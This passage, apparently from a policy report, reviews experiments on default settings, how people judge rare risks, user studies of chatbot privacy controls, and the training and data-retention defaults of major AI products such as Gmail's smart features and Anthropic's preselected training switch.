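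For survey contact, the default effect disappeared: 61.1% agreed when refusal was preselected, and 60.5% agreed when agreement was preselected. The wording had a large effect, with 91.7% agreeing when the question read "Notify me" but only 28.9% when it read "Do NOT notify me".

The most likely explanation for this gap is that many people misread the question. Mechanical Turk workers get paid for surveys, so most presumably wanted to hear about more surveys. With the wording "Notify me", 92% chose "yes". With "Do NOT notify me", anyone who wanted more surveys had to choose "no", yet 71% chose "yes".

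A further test, which offered information about organ donation to half the sample, fits the same explanation. When the question read "Send me more information", 24.9% accepted, compared with 64.6% when it read "Do NOT send me more information". Many of the second group probably chose "no" to mean "no, thanks" and signed up by mistake.

Chandrashekar and colleagues doubt that confusion explains their results, partly because agreement under the negative wording was similar whichever answer was preselected. They favour a theory about how people justify choosing and rejecting things. But people can overlook the word "NOT" under any default, so the similar agreement doesn't rule out confusion. Users could make the same mistake with a switch labelled "Don't use my messages for training", and the company would record the result as their choice.

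The organ-donation information test did show a default effect, with acceptance rising from 37.3% under opt-in to 50.2% under opt-out. (Chandrashekar and colleagues write in their abstract that this test found none, which doesn't match their results.)

Under the clear wording, preselecting agreement instead of refusal raised agreement to survey contact from 88.6% to 93.1%, compared with a rise from 59.9% to 89.2% in 2002. Misreading doesn't explain why the effect was so small. Both groups were keen on surveys, since about nine in ten agreed when nothing was preselected. Chance may have inflated the effect in the original experiment, or people who earn money from surveys may read such questions more carefully.

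The replication is also relevant to companies' frequent reassurance that users can change their minds later. Chandrashekar and colleagues told some participants that their consent to organ donation would lapse after three years unless they renewed it. Of these, 70.3% agreed, compared with 65.8% of those who were told nothing about a time limit, a difference that could be due to chance. The choice was hypothetical, though, and consent that lapses after three years is somewhat different from a setting that users can change at any time.

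### What the average effect means in percentage points

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people and found an average default effect of *d* = 0.68. *d* is the difference between two groups in standard deviations, which lets researchers combine studies that measure different things. For yes-or-no choices, this effect came to about 27 percentage points.

The effects varied widely around the average. Of the 58 results, 46 showed a clear effect in the expected direction, ten showed no clear effect, and two showed that the default made people less likely to choose the default option. Chance accounts for only about 2% of the variation between results. Defaults had larger effects on consumer decisions and smaller effects on environmental ones. A company therefore can't rely on the average alone to predict the effect for its own product.

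Mertens and colleagues published a broader meta-analysis in 2022 of *nudges*, which are changes to how a choice is presented that leave every option open and barely alter what each one costs. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) reports that the meta-analysis covered 447 effects from 212 publications, with an average of d = 0.43. Behlen and colleagues give its average for defaults alone as 0.62.

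Many researchers think these averages are too high because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the Mertens data, combining several statistical corrections for this bias. The average for all nudges fell from 0.43 to 0.04. The average for "structure" nudges, which include defaults, fell from 0.58 to 0.12, or to 0.23 when the team used only the most precise result from each study.

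For yes-or-no outcomes, Jachimowicz and colleagues calculated d with an arcsine formula:

d = 2 × arcsin(√p₂) − 2 × arcsin(√p₁)

Here p₁ is the share of people who end up with the feature under opt-in, and p₂ is the share under opt-out. If p₁ is 20% and d is 0.68, p₂ is about 52%. The table applies the same formula to the other estimates to give a rough idea of their size.

| Estimate | d | If 5% have it under opt-in | If 20% do | If 50% do |
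|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defaults (Jachimowicz and colleagues) | 0.68 | 29% under opt-out | 52% | 81% |
| All nudges (Mertens and colleagues) | 0.43 | 18% | 39% | 71% |
| "Structure" nudges, most precise results (Maier and colleagues) | 0.23 | 11% | 30% | 61% |
| "Structure" nudges, all results (Maier and colleagues) | 0.12 | 8% | 25% | 56% |
| All nudges, corrected (Maier and colleagues) | 0.04 | 6% | 22% | 52% |

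In the worked example, default-on would expose about 32 million more people if d = 0.68 and 5 million more if d = 0.12, instead of 75 million. There would be about 320 and 50 extra victims each year, respectively, instead of 750.

### How much of the effect is publication bias?

Maier and colleagues call the evidence on structure nudges undecided. Their corrected estimate of the effect is 0.12, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.43, so it's compatible with both no effect and a large one. Structure nudges also include many interventions other than defaults.

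Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, applied three other corrections to the Mertens data and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08. They still make an exception to the title's claim for defaults, citing Jachimowicz and colleagues, so the exception rests on published studies that could have the same problem.

Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for publication bias. Their test suggested that studies with *large* effects were missing, and filling them in raised the average effect to 0.80. They advise caution because such tests are unreliable when results vary this much. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* gives a default effect of 0.58 from 14 observations, with an interval from 0.17 to 1.00. The blog Data Colada criticises meta-analysis as a whole, using the Mertens paper as a typical example.

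In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) avoided the problem of unpublished results by obtaining every trial that two American "nudge units" had run for government agencies. The 126 trials they analysed covered more than 23 million people. On average, a nudge raised the share of people who did what the agency wanted by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals. In the published version of the paper, they attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples.

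DellaVigna and Linos left default changes out of their main analysis, so the figure of 1.4 points does not estimate the effect of defaults. The agencies had tested a default change in only one trial, and most of their nudges were reminders, simpler letters and the like. DellaVigna and Linos write that defaults tend to have larger effects. Their results are still a good reason to distrust small published experiments, including the one with 39 people per group.

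The evidence suggests that defaults change choices, probably more than most other nudges do. But an effect of 27 points looks too high for a simple question on a screen that everyone reads. In the large replication, the default shifted choices by zero to 13 points, depending on the question.

### Changing a setting without changing behaviour

A default can also sign people up for something they never use. Behlen and colleagues tested this at a German university where students normally have to register for each exam. They had some students registered automatically, with the option to withdraw. When automatic registration covered all first-semester exams, students averaged 0.27 more registrations at the end of the sign-up period, but the difference disappeared by exam day. When it covered only statistics, registrations rose by 5 points and stayed up, but across the whole sample no more students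 sat or passed the exam.

Among students who had previously answered an unrelated university survey, automatic registration raised the share who passed statistics by 11 to 12 percentage points in one of the two degree programmes. Behlen and colleagues had not preregistered this comparison, so the result needs repeating.

Turning an AI feature on by default may increase the exposure of personal data much more than it increases the benefit. An assistant that is on by default can process a user's mail without any effort from the user, but a drafting tool only helps people who use it. Automatic summaries are an exception because they appear without the user asking for them.

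### Can companies talk users out of a protective default?

In most of these experiments, a neutral designer sets a default and then leaves people alone. Willis argues that companies instead make it hard to leave defaults that suit them and campaign against those that don't. She therefore expects defaults that allow tracking to be too "sticky", keeping people who would leave if they were well informed. Defaults that forbid tracking would be too "slippery", because people would give up protection they would want if they understood it.

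Her main example of a slippery default is overdraft coverage at American banks. Regulators stopped banks from charging for overdrafts on cash withdrawals and one-off card payments unless the customer had agreed to the service. They hoped most people would stay with the cheaper default, as they do with workplace pensions. But most of the low-income, frequently overdrawn customers the rule was meant to protect appear to have signed up.

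The banks telephoned customers, had tellers promote overdraft coverage and put sign-up buttons on cash machines. One bank's advertisement read "Don't lose your ATM & Debit Card Overdraft Protection", which presented the new protection from overdraft fees as a loss. Some banks required new customers to answer yes or no, so keeping the default took as much effort as leaving it. In a survey Willis cites, 60% of those who signed up said an important reason was to avoid a fee if their card was declined, although a declined card costs nothing. Almost half signed up at least partly to stop the marketing.

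Her example of a sticky default is banks' sharing of customer data. Customers generally dislike the sharing, and American law lets them opt out of some of it, but according to a 2001 news report only 0.5% had done so. In laboratory tests, people understood even the regulators' model notices poorly.

These case histories are not experiments, and some overdrawn customers may have wanted the service. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* predicts that requiring a clear affirmative act will lead to far less disclosure than an opt-out rule if everything else is identical. The cases point to a weakness in that prediction, because companies design the screens and everything else is therefore rarely identical.

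Cookie banners ask website visitors to accept tracking. One experiment in *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025) tested "bright" patterns, which steer people towards the more private answer. Making that answer the default multiplied the odds of consent by 0.47, and making consent harder to choose multiplied them by 0.38. Visual styling had no notable effect. If 80% of visitors would otherwise consent, these odds ratios imply that about 65% would do so with the private default and 60% when consent was harder to choose.

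So a protective default can work on a consent screen, which counts against the most pessimistic reading of Willis. But obstruction had at least as large an effect, and a company that must set a protective default could use obstruction to steer people away from it. Wording also affected choices in the survey experiments. A rule that fixes the default but lets the company write the question and repeat it leaves the company considerable influence over what people choose.

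People may also fail to notice when a screen's design influences their choice. In the cookie experiments, participants reported slightly more control over their data when the design made one of the answers harder to choose. A company therefore can't show that its consent screen is fair by asking users whether they felt in control.

Disclosure may not help much either. According to a review in *Emotion Beyond Bias*, people's susceptibility to a nudge depends on whether they already wanted the option, not on whether anyone tells them about the nudge. This suggests that a default has less influence on someone who has a strong reason to refuse and sees the setting in time.

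### What the experiments leave open for AI features

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have randomised the default of an AI feature that uses personal data. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compares 600 people with AI models built to imitate them, but the defaults it randomised were for organ donation and green energy. Companies can easily run such tests on their own users, and some may have done so without publishing the results.

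The closest recent evidence is an observational study of website owners. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) examines how sites tell AI companies not to train on their content. Between 15% and 78% of these opt-outs came from a default set by the site's technology provider. When providers offered the option without a default, most owners didn't use it. This pattern fits the experiments, but providers and their customers differ in many ways besides the default.

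The experiments are hard to apply to an inbox assistant because nearly everyone in them saw the question. In a real product, many people never see the setting, so the default effect could be much larger than 27 points, perhaps as large as the 75 in the worked example. Prominently asking users to choose would probably be closer to the experimental conditions. *Users' Activity Logs* (2026) cites research in which participants preferred to choose each privacy setting themselves rather than have defaults, mainly because they wanted to make informed decisions.

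Another problem is that the experiments had low stakes, though defaults can still affect choices when the stakes are higher. Johnson and colleagues describe a choice worth hundreds of dollars in American car insurance, where 75% of drivers kept the right to sue when it was included by default, but only 20% paid for it when they had to add it. They also cite a study of workplace pensions in which participation among new employees rose from 49% to 86% when enrolment became automatic. But drivers can see a premium and employees can see a deduction from their pay, while people who leave an inbox assistant on see no such loss unless something goes wrong.

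The survey and organ-donation experiments also recorded each person's answer to only one request. An AI company can ask again next month, add new uses of data to an old consent, or present the feature as something the user is about to lose. A more realistic experiment would randomly assign new users to have the feature on by default, have it off by default, or make an active choice, and follow them through several months of prompts and updates. Researchers would then ask users whether they knew what the feature was doing and wanted to keep it. The company should discard the data after each use and, at the end, tell the people assigned to default-on that the feature had been running.

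## How people decide about harms that are rare but severe

Most of the experiments on defaults asked people about minor choices, such as whether they wanted another survey. Users of an inbox assistant have to weigh a small daily convenience against a very small chance of disaster, which was 1 in 100,000 a year in the worked example. Some people treat a risk that small as zero, while others pay many times its expected cost to get rid of it. Their response depends heavily on how they learn about the risk.

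### Reading about a risk and living with one

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues tested how 100 Israeli students respond to rare events in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004). In one problem, students could lose 3 points for certain or take a gamble with a 10% chance of losing 32 points and a 90% chance of losing nothing. Each point was worth 2 cents. The gamble was slightly worse, with an average loss of 3.2 points.

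Half the students read a description of the options. The other half saw two buttons with no odds on them. Each click showed one outcome drawn at random from that option, and the students could click for free as often as they liked before making the choice that counted. Of those who read the description, 64% took the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who learned by clicking. Each percentage comes from only 25 students, but the gap averaged 36 percentage points across six such problems. Every gap was in the direction that would be expected if people gave rare outcomes too much weight after reading about them and too little after learning from experience.

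Much of this comes from small samples. The median student clicked about seven times on each button, and someone who draws seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing a loss that occurs on 10% of draws. Fox and Hadar suggested in 2006 that such sampling error explains the discrepancy. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that people underweight rare events more than sampling error can explain.

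The dispute hardly matters for an AI feature. If the risk of serious harm is 1 in 100,000 a year, nearly all users will finish their first year without experiencing it, and even someone who weighed their experience perfectly would conclude that the risk was close to zero. The students also saw every loss they drew, whereas victims of a leak often don't learn what caused their harm.

A default therefore also affects how people learn about a risk. If the feature is on from the start, many users see months of harmless summaries before they read anything about the danger. If they have to choose first, they read about the feature with no experience of it, which may lead them to give a rare harm more weight. People who keep a feature that was already on may therefore be too little concerned about the risk, while people who refuse it on a consent screen may be too concerned. The comparison with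 the experiment is loose, though, because consent screens rarely give odds, so people reading them usually have neither a proper description of the risk nor any experience of it.

### Paying nothing or paying far too much

Giving up email summaries to avoid a leak is like buying insurance, in that a person accepts a small certain loss to avoid a small chance of a large one. In *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977), Slovic and colleagues reported laboratory studies in which people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. Standard economic theory predicts the opposite, since people who dislike risk should most want cover against ruin. One explanation the researchers discussed was that people refuse to protect themselves against any loss whose probability falls below some threshold.

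Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985), in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, consider it understandable that people ignore dangers whose probability falls below some threshold. People have a "finite reservoir of concern", and anyone who worried about every remote danger would get nothing else done.

Not everyone ignores small risks. McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, had people bid real money for insurance against a $4 loss, at probabilities from 1% to 90%. Average bids were close to the expected loss except at 1%, where some people bid nothing and others bid far more than the expected loss of 4 cents. With a $40 loss, the same split appeared and lasted through 50 rounds. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* describes a similar split in an experiment with large sums.

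An average can hide individual errors in judging a risk. Suppose a leak's expected harm is $1 a year per user, and half of an assistant's users would pay nothing to avoid it while the other half would pay $2 a year. The average equals the expected harm, even though every user has misjudged it. A company that surveyed its users and looked only at the average would conclude that they understood the risk.

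Ignoring a small risk can also be reasonable. Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, describe people who would decide sensibly if they knew the odds but have to spend time or money to find them out. If the search doesn't seem worth it, they don't bother. The search would be especially unrewarding for a new AI feature, because the company may not know the odds either.

The people who pay too much may be making a mistake that Sunstein (2002) describes in *Probability Neglect*. When a danger stirs strong emotions, people focus on how bad the outcome would be and give little thought to how unlikely it is. He cites experiments with electric shocks and arsenic, as well as public reactions to anthrax and abandoned waste dumps.

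*Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020) summarises research on natural disasters in which people ignore the danger before a disaster, pay close attention just after it, and forget again when nothing further happens. Users may therefore choose a different privacy setting in the week of a big data breach than they would in a quiet month.

People also misjudge which dangers are common. Slovic and colleagues describe a study in which people estimated how many Americans die each year from various causes. They thought accidents killed about as many people as diseases, when diseases killed about 15 times as many. They tended to overestimate dramatic causes, such as fires and homicides, and to underestimate causes that kill one person at a time, such as emphysema. Privacy harms probably follow the same pattern. Exposures like a husband reading a summary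 on the family tablet are probably more common than break-ins affecting millions of accounts, but only the break-ins make the news.

### Do people who leave settings alone care about privacy?

Many people say they worry about privacy but hand over personal data for a small discount or never open their privacy settings. Researchers call this gap the *privacy paradox*. A company might take it as evidence that the worry isn't serious and that default-on release gives people what they really want.

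One problem with this argument is that people don't have a fixed price for privacy. In the gift-card experiment mentioned in the previous section, Alessandro Acquisti and co-authors gave shoppers either a $10 card that kept purchases anonymous or a $12 card that linked them to the shopper's name, and let them swap. About half the shoppers who started with the anonymous card kept it, turning down an extra $2. Only about one in ten of those who started with the $12 card gave up $2 for anonymity.

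This complicates the expected-harm formula, which requires a price for the harm. If that price depends on which setting people start with, the company's choice of default affects the number it uses to justify that choice.

Researchers disagree about what causes the gap. Some attribute it to faulty reasoning. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2026) cites Acquisti's explanation that people can't work through all the consequences of disclosure and care far more about immediate convenience than later harm.

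Others doubt that the privacy paradox exists. The legal scholar Daniel Solove argues that a decision to share particular data in a particular situation is weak evidence of how much someone values privacy in general. Kwesi and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis by Baruh and colleagues, which found no significant difference between what people intended to do about privacy online and what they did. The apparent gap between people's stated concern and their behavior may be partly due to comparing a broad survey question with a narrow act.

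A third explanation is resignation. In Kwesi and colleagues' study, 59 of 354 chatbot users, or about one in six, thought no control could meaningfully protect them. One said deleting a Facebook account wouldn't make Facebook delete its copy of the data. These people may care a great deal about privacy and still leave every setting unchanged.

Some people also don't know how long companies keep their data. *Users' Activity Logs* cites a survey of smart-speaker owners by Malkin and colleagues in which fewer than half knew that the company kept their recordings permanently, and 41% wrongly believed it kept them only temporarily. Even among owners who knew they could delete recordings, 68% had never done so.

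All of these explanations are probably true of some people, but they call for different remedies. Better information can help someone who doesn't know about the recordings. It won't do much for someone who knows about them but thinks the delete button is a sham, and who needs a reason to believe it works, such as an outside check. A well-timed question may help more than either for someone who keeps putting off checking the settings. None of the explanations supports the company's argument that people who do nothing are content.

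### What chatbot users know and do about privacy controls

Kwesi and colleagues looked at 87 chatbot apps and identified nine kinds of privacy and security control. They then surveyed 354 American adults who used chatbots for emotional or social support at least once a month. Each person read descriptions of four of the nine controls, one at a time, so about 157 people saw each control. They rated how each control would change their willingness to use a chatbot for such conversations and how protected they would feel.

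The table gives the results for four controls. An odds ratio below 1 means people rated the control lower than the baseline, the ability to delete a conversation.

| Control | Had used it in emotional conversations | Willingness to use the chatbot (odds ratio) | Feeling of protection (odds ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a conversation | 46% | 1 | 1 |
| Delete the account and all data | 25% | 1.07 | 1.11 |
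| Opt out of model training | 14% | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Process data only on the device | 4% | 0.25 | 0.35 |

As a rough illustration, if 60% of people said a delete button would make them more willing to use the chatbot, an odds ratio of 0.31 implies that about 32% would say the same about the training opt-out. The result compares the opt-out with deletion, so it doesn't show that people would rather have no opt-out at all.

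Participants gave several reasons for disliking the opt-out. Some didn't understand how training works, and one wasn't sure whether training would affect only their own chatbot or everybody's. Others understood it and resented giving a company valuable data for free. Many first considered that their conversations might train a model when they read about the switch, and some doubted that turning it off would prevent this.

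An honest control can make people trust a product less. Companies therefore have an incentive to keep quiet about training, which is a good reason for regulators not to leave the decision to them.

The ranking also has little to do with how much each control protects people. Processing data only on the device prevents a leak from the company's servers, but it scored lowest on willingness, and some participants mistook it for a speed setting or a way to continue a conversation on another device. Deletion did well because people understood it, but it can't remove a message from a model already trained on it. A company that chose its controls by popularity could therefore offer deletion and still train on all its users' data.

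Many participants were thinking about people they knew, and several wanted an extra login step to keep out family members or a "snoopy spouse". Participants felt about as protected by the extra login as by deletion, but it made them less willing to use the chatbot, partly because logging in is a burden for somebody in distress. The ratings were for imaginary chatbots, and the survey left out people who avoid chatbots, who may do so because of privacy concerns.

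Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, observed ten computer science students at an American university using an imitation of ChatGPT for ordinary tasks, such as summarising emails and searching a housing contract. The material contained invented names, addresses and social security numbers. The researchers didn't tell the students that the study was about privacy.

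In the first session, none of the ten students used the built-in controls for training and memory, which were in the same place as in the real product. Eight showed no sign of thinking about privacy. In the second session, a panel appeared whenever a student tried to send certain kinds of personal data. It had options to remove or disguise the data and shortcuts to the two controls. Eight students noticed the controls this time, and five used at least one. Four opted out of training and two switched off memory, including one who did both.

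The panel always came in the second session, so some of the change may be due to practice. The students' reasons are still informative. One said they normally paste everything in and don't use privacy features, but used this one because it was easy to reach. Another intended to opt out of training but decided to keep sharing after reading the explanation, which was taken from ChatGPT's own settings. A third admitted to being more careful with their own contact details than with other people's, so bystanders' data may be less well protected.

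Small interview studies can show why people do things, but they can't give population rates. Even if the ten students were a random sample of users, a result of five out of ten would be compatible with anywhere from 19% to 81% of users changing their settings when shown a panel. By the same calculation as for a trial without incidents, zero out of ten is compatible with as many as 26% of users finding the controls without help. The survey's figure of 14% is more reliable, but it is based on about 22 people and applies only to Americans who regularly confide in chatbots.

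Interviews are most useful for uncovering misunderstandings. *Users' Activity Logs* reanalyses 2021 interviews with 30 Google account holders in Saudi Arabia about the records Google keeps of their searches, videos and movements. Several thought they were protecting themselves from Google by clearing their browser's history or using private browsing. Those steps keep the records off the device, but Google can still have a copy on its servers.

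Most participants had kept Google's default settings, but most also thought Google kept data for too long. One opened the settings only when something went wrong, and another was afraid that changing anything might break the email. An engineer looking at the usage figures would conclude that these people had accepted the defaults, but some disliked the settings and others were afraid to change them.

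People also have mistaken beliefs about the law and about how chatbots work. According to earlier research cited by Kwesi and colleagues, many people believe that HIPAA, the American health privacy law, protects what they tell a chatbot, though it doesn't cover most of these services. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) cites a study of British users who had little awareness of privacy risks and trouble understanding what the privacy features did. If someone leaves a setting on because they think a law protects them, the company can't infer from that choice how they value the risk.

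### Which information helps

Giving the total over a longer period can make a small risk easier to take seriously. In the American figures that Slovic and colleagues used in 1985, a single car journey had about a 1 in 3.5 million chance of ending in a fatal accident. Over 50 years of driving, the chance of dying in a crash was about 1% and the chance of at least one disabling injury was 33%. People who were encouraged to think about a lifetime of driving viewed seat belts more favourably than people who thought about a single trip.

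Chaudhry and colleagues tested whether people are more likely to protect themselves against a rare loss when its probability is stated over many rounds. Participants started with $95 and chose between losing 45 cents for certain and taking a 1% chance of losing $45. They made this choice 15 times and saw the result after each round, though only about one in 100 participants played for real money. Some were told that the chance of a loss was 1% per round, and others that it was 26% over 30 rounds, which is the same risk. The 26% figure raised the share who took the certain loss by 11.7 percentage points, from 58%. In a version about flood insurance with people who lived in flood-prone areas, the increase was 5.7 points.

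This won't do much for the inbox assistant, because a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 adds up to only 0.03% over 30 years, which still looks like nothing. Telling people what raises their own risk would probably help more. In the earlier example, vulnerable users faced a yearly risk of 1 in 5,000, or 0.6% over 30 years. A notice could say that summaries may appear on any shared tablet, and that anyone hiding something from a person at home should leave them off. Someone planning to leave a violent partner would learn more from that than from an average across 100 million users.

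At launch, the company doesn't know the risk and can say so. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* found that when the odds were vague rather than exact, fewer people refused to pay anything for insurance, and those willing to pay offered more. Admitting that nobody knows the odds may therefore get more attention than giving a tiny number, but it could also make already anxious people more likely to overreact. A company that has run a trial could also report the highest risk consistent with the results.

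Omissions from a notice matter too. Slovic and colleagues showed people a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start. People judged it about equally complete whether or not half the causes were missing, and experienced mechanics did no better. A consent screen that mentions hackers but not shared tablets could mislead users in the same way, even if it is accurate.

A promise to remove one risk completely can also seem better than it is. Slovic and colleagues told one group of students about a vaccine that would protect half its recipients against a disease affecting 20% of the population. A second group read about two equally likely strains, each affecting 10%, and a vaccine that gave complete protection against one. Both vaccines cut the risk from 20% to 10%, but 40% of the first group said they would get vaccinated, compared with 57% of the second. A promise never to train on users' email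 may reassure people in the same way, even though it doesn't change the risks of theft and accidental exposure.

Concrete cases get people's attention more reliably than numbers do. Sunstein argues in *Worst-Case Scenarios* that people are far more likely to protect themselves when reminded of cases that went badly. But according to his account of probability neglect, a frightening story can also make people overreact. It seems sensible to present the story together with how often the harm occurs, although the experiments on rare risks described here didn't test that combination for an AI feature.

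Prompts at the moment of use spare people from having to remember anything. In the study by Hadi Nezhad and colleagues, four students began leaving out some personal details themselves after seeing the panel. But the panel recognised only certain kinds of data, and four students who noticed or suspected other sensitive details, such as a bank account number, did nothing about them. One student stopped disguising personal data after switching off training and memory. Kwesi and colleagues cite earlier research on this "control paradox", in which people given more control over their data disclose more and can end up at greater risk.

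More information doesn't always make people more cautious. *Users' Activity Logs* cites a study by Farke and colleagues in which people looked at the records Google kept about them. More than a third were surprised by how much Google had recorded, yet seeing the records tended to make people less worried and more aware of the benefits. They may have been reasonably reassured because the records were dull, or the records may not have shown them what Google or a thief could infer.

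### How long a warning works

The effect of the 26% figure in Chaudhry and colleagues' experiments didn't fade over 15 rounds, even for people who never saw a loss. In the first experiment, the share of people choosing the gamble rose by about 1 percentage point per round in both groups while no losses occurred, but the gap between the groups stayed the same. This is encouraging, though 15 rounds in one online session are very different from months of opening an inbox every morning.

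Research on product warnings gives more reason for doubt. Conzola's *Effects of Advertising on Product Risk Perception and Warning Effectiveness* describes a "familiarity effect" found across many types of product. The more familiar people are with something, the less likely they are to notice, read, remember or obey a warning about it. Within weeks, users would probably stop noticing a message that appears above every email summary.

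A warning about a product's side effects can later make people more likely to buy it. The American consumer group Public Citizen reported on a study of advertisements with and without such warnings. Soon after seeing the advertisement, people who had read the warning were less likely to buy the product. Two weeks later, or when delivery was three months away, they bought more than people who had seen only the benefits. The researchers think the side effects fade from people's minds while the impression of an honest seller remains. If this also applies to privacy notices, a frank warning at sign-up could make people more trusting a few months later, when the company asks to use more of their data.

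For these reasons, it makes sense to warn people before they start using a feature and again when the risk changes, such as when an update lets an assistant send email, rather than every day. With default-on release, the warning often comes too late. Barron, Leider and Stack (2008), in *The effect of safe experience on a warnings' impact*, point out that people often hear about a danger only after they have done the risky thing safely. Someone who first learns what an assistant does with their mail after six months of useful summaries has six months of apparent evidence that the warning doesn't apply to them.

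## What AI products set by default and how many users change it

Most large chatbot makers train their models on what people type unless the user objects. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues at Stanford (2025) checked this for six American developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They started with each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed the links to further policies and help pages. They also opened a new account with each chatbot to see which documents it showed to users. They read and coded the resulting 28 documents by hand.

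The researchers conclude that all six developers appear to train on chats by default, but the evidence is uneven. Amazon's privacy policy didn't mention AI training, so they relied on a notice inside the chatbot saying that Amazon may use people's interactions to improve its services. Their summary table lists Amazon's default as "not specified". They also contradict themselves on Google, listing a way to opt out in their table but reporting no clear way in their text.

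Business customers, unlike consumers, are usually opted out of training by default. OpenAI, for example, trains on organisations' data only if they explicitly opt in. Google varies the default by age, and trains on teenagers' chats only if they opt in. So companies choose the default for each group of users, and default-on training isn't technically necessary.

Storage periods differ even more. Google kept Gemini chats for 18 months unless the user picked another period, but it kept chats seen by human reviewers for three years. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI could keep chats indefinitely. All this information comes from company policies, which describe what a company allows itself to do, so a company that "may" train on chats could be using all of them or hardly any.

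### What a user can switch off

In an October 2026 review, Kochar and colleagues listed every privacy control they could find in the documentation of 30 AI products, a total of 788 settings and actions. They took 22 companies from rankings of the largest technology firms, the most valuable AI companies and the most-used chatbots. Four had no suitable product, so the 30 products came from the other 18. A language model fetched the documentation pages, a separate agent rechecked them, and the researchers reviewed each page.

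People could delete data in 27 of 30 products and opt out of model training in 18 of the 29 to which the question applied. They could turn off or limit memory in 18 of 28 products, and stop unprompted suggestions and background activity in 8 of 24. Only 6 of 30 let them refuse review by human staff, which may be a greater concern for people who share sensitive information.

The sample includes tools for software developers, and some of the 11 products without a training opt-out may not need one because they never train on customers' data. Kochar and colleagues didn't test whether the controls work. They read the US documentation, so they may have missed settings available only in other countries.

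Some controls do less than their names suggest. Anthropic keeps Claude's "incognito" chats for 30 days, and Google keeps Gemini's "temporary" chats for 72 hours. If users turn off Gemini's activity record and later submit feedback, they also send Google their chats from the last 24 hours.

The table shows the defaults for some of the best-known products. The entries for May 2025 come from King and colleagues, and the companies may have changed these defaults since.

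| Product | What happens if the user changes nothing | How to refuse | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Chats train models, and memory is on | Settings | May 2025 |
| Claude | The training switch is already on when the user presses "Accept" | Switch on the same screen, or settings later | October 2025 |
| Gemini app | Chats train models | An opt-out exists, but the policies don't explain it clearly | May 2025 |
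| Gmail smart features | On, except in the European Economic Area, Japan, Switzerland and the UK | Settings, in two places | December 2026 |
| Microsoft Copilot (consumer version) | Chats train models, except those of signed-in under-18s, and personalisation is on | Settings | May 2025 |
| Meta AI | Chats train models | No clear route | May 2025 |
| Apple's Siri AI | Audio and text don't train models unless the user agrees during setup | "Not Now" button | September 2026 |

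### One Gmail, two defaults

Gmail is a rare case of one company choosing opposite defaults for the same feature, depending on where the user lives. Google says that smart features are off by default for people who live in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Japan, Switzerland or the UK. For organisations' accounts, Google says the features are on by default in all other regions, which include the United States. For personal accounts, Google lists only the places where they are off by default, so it is a fairly safe inference that they are on by default in the United States.

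One Google setting controls features within Gmail, Chat and Meet, such as sorting mail into tabs and suggesting the next words of a sentence. A second lets Google use the same content across its office products, including for Gemini's summaries and drafts. A third shares it with products such as Maps and Wallet. Malwarebytes' *Gmail can read your emails and attachments to power "smart features"*, which the security firm had to correct, is still useful for pointing out that a full opt-out requires changing settings in two separate places.

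Opting out can also mean losing a feature the user wants. The same switch controls Gemini's summaries and the feature that adds flight bookings from Gmail to the calendar, so users who turn off the summaries also lose the calendar entries. An American user who leaves the switch on may want Gemini, or may just want to see their flights.

Google introduced the original setting in 2020. Manoharan (2020), a Google product manager, wrote in *New settings for smart features and personalization in Gmail* that the company wanted people to use smart features "because you find value in using them, not because they're simply there". Turning the features on by default is hard to reconcile with that aim. An active choice, such as the pop-up that Google has used in Europe and Japan, would fit it better.

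Google says smart features are off by default in Europe, but this may not always hold. Brinkmann (2025), in *Gemini in Gmail may have been enabled by default*, found them on in one of his own accounts. But this was a single account, and he could have turned them on himself by answering a pop-up years earlier.

In Europe, Google treats switching the features on as consent to run them. It may then use the same content to improve them, without asking separately, on the legal ground of legitimate interest. What it learns this way may persist after the user switches the feature off or deletes the mail.

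### Anthropic's preselected answer

Until September 2025, Anthropic trained Claude on consumers' chats only if they had explicitly opted in. Under the new policy, Anthropic says it may use chats and coding sessions "if you choose to allow us to". In *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, Wheeler (2025), writing for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes to online terms, describes the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out. King and colleagues describe it the same way in their text, but a footnote in their paper mistakenly reverses the direction.

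Anthropic showed existing Claude users a pop-up about updated terms with a large black "Accept" button. A smaller switch allowed training on their chats and was already on, as a screenshot in The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent* shows. To opt out, users had to turn off the switch and then press "Accept", according to BGR's *Anthropic Will Train Claude On Your Chats*. They could also press "Not now" to put off the decision until the deadline, according to ICAI's *Anthropic's Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default*. Anthropic later moved the deadline from 28 September to 8 October.

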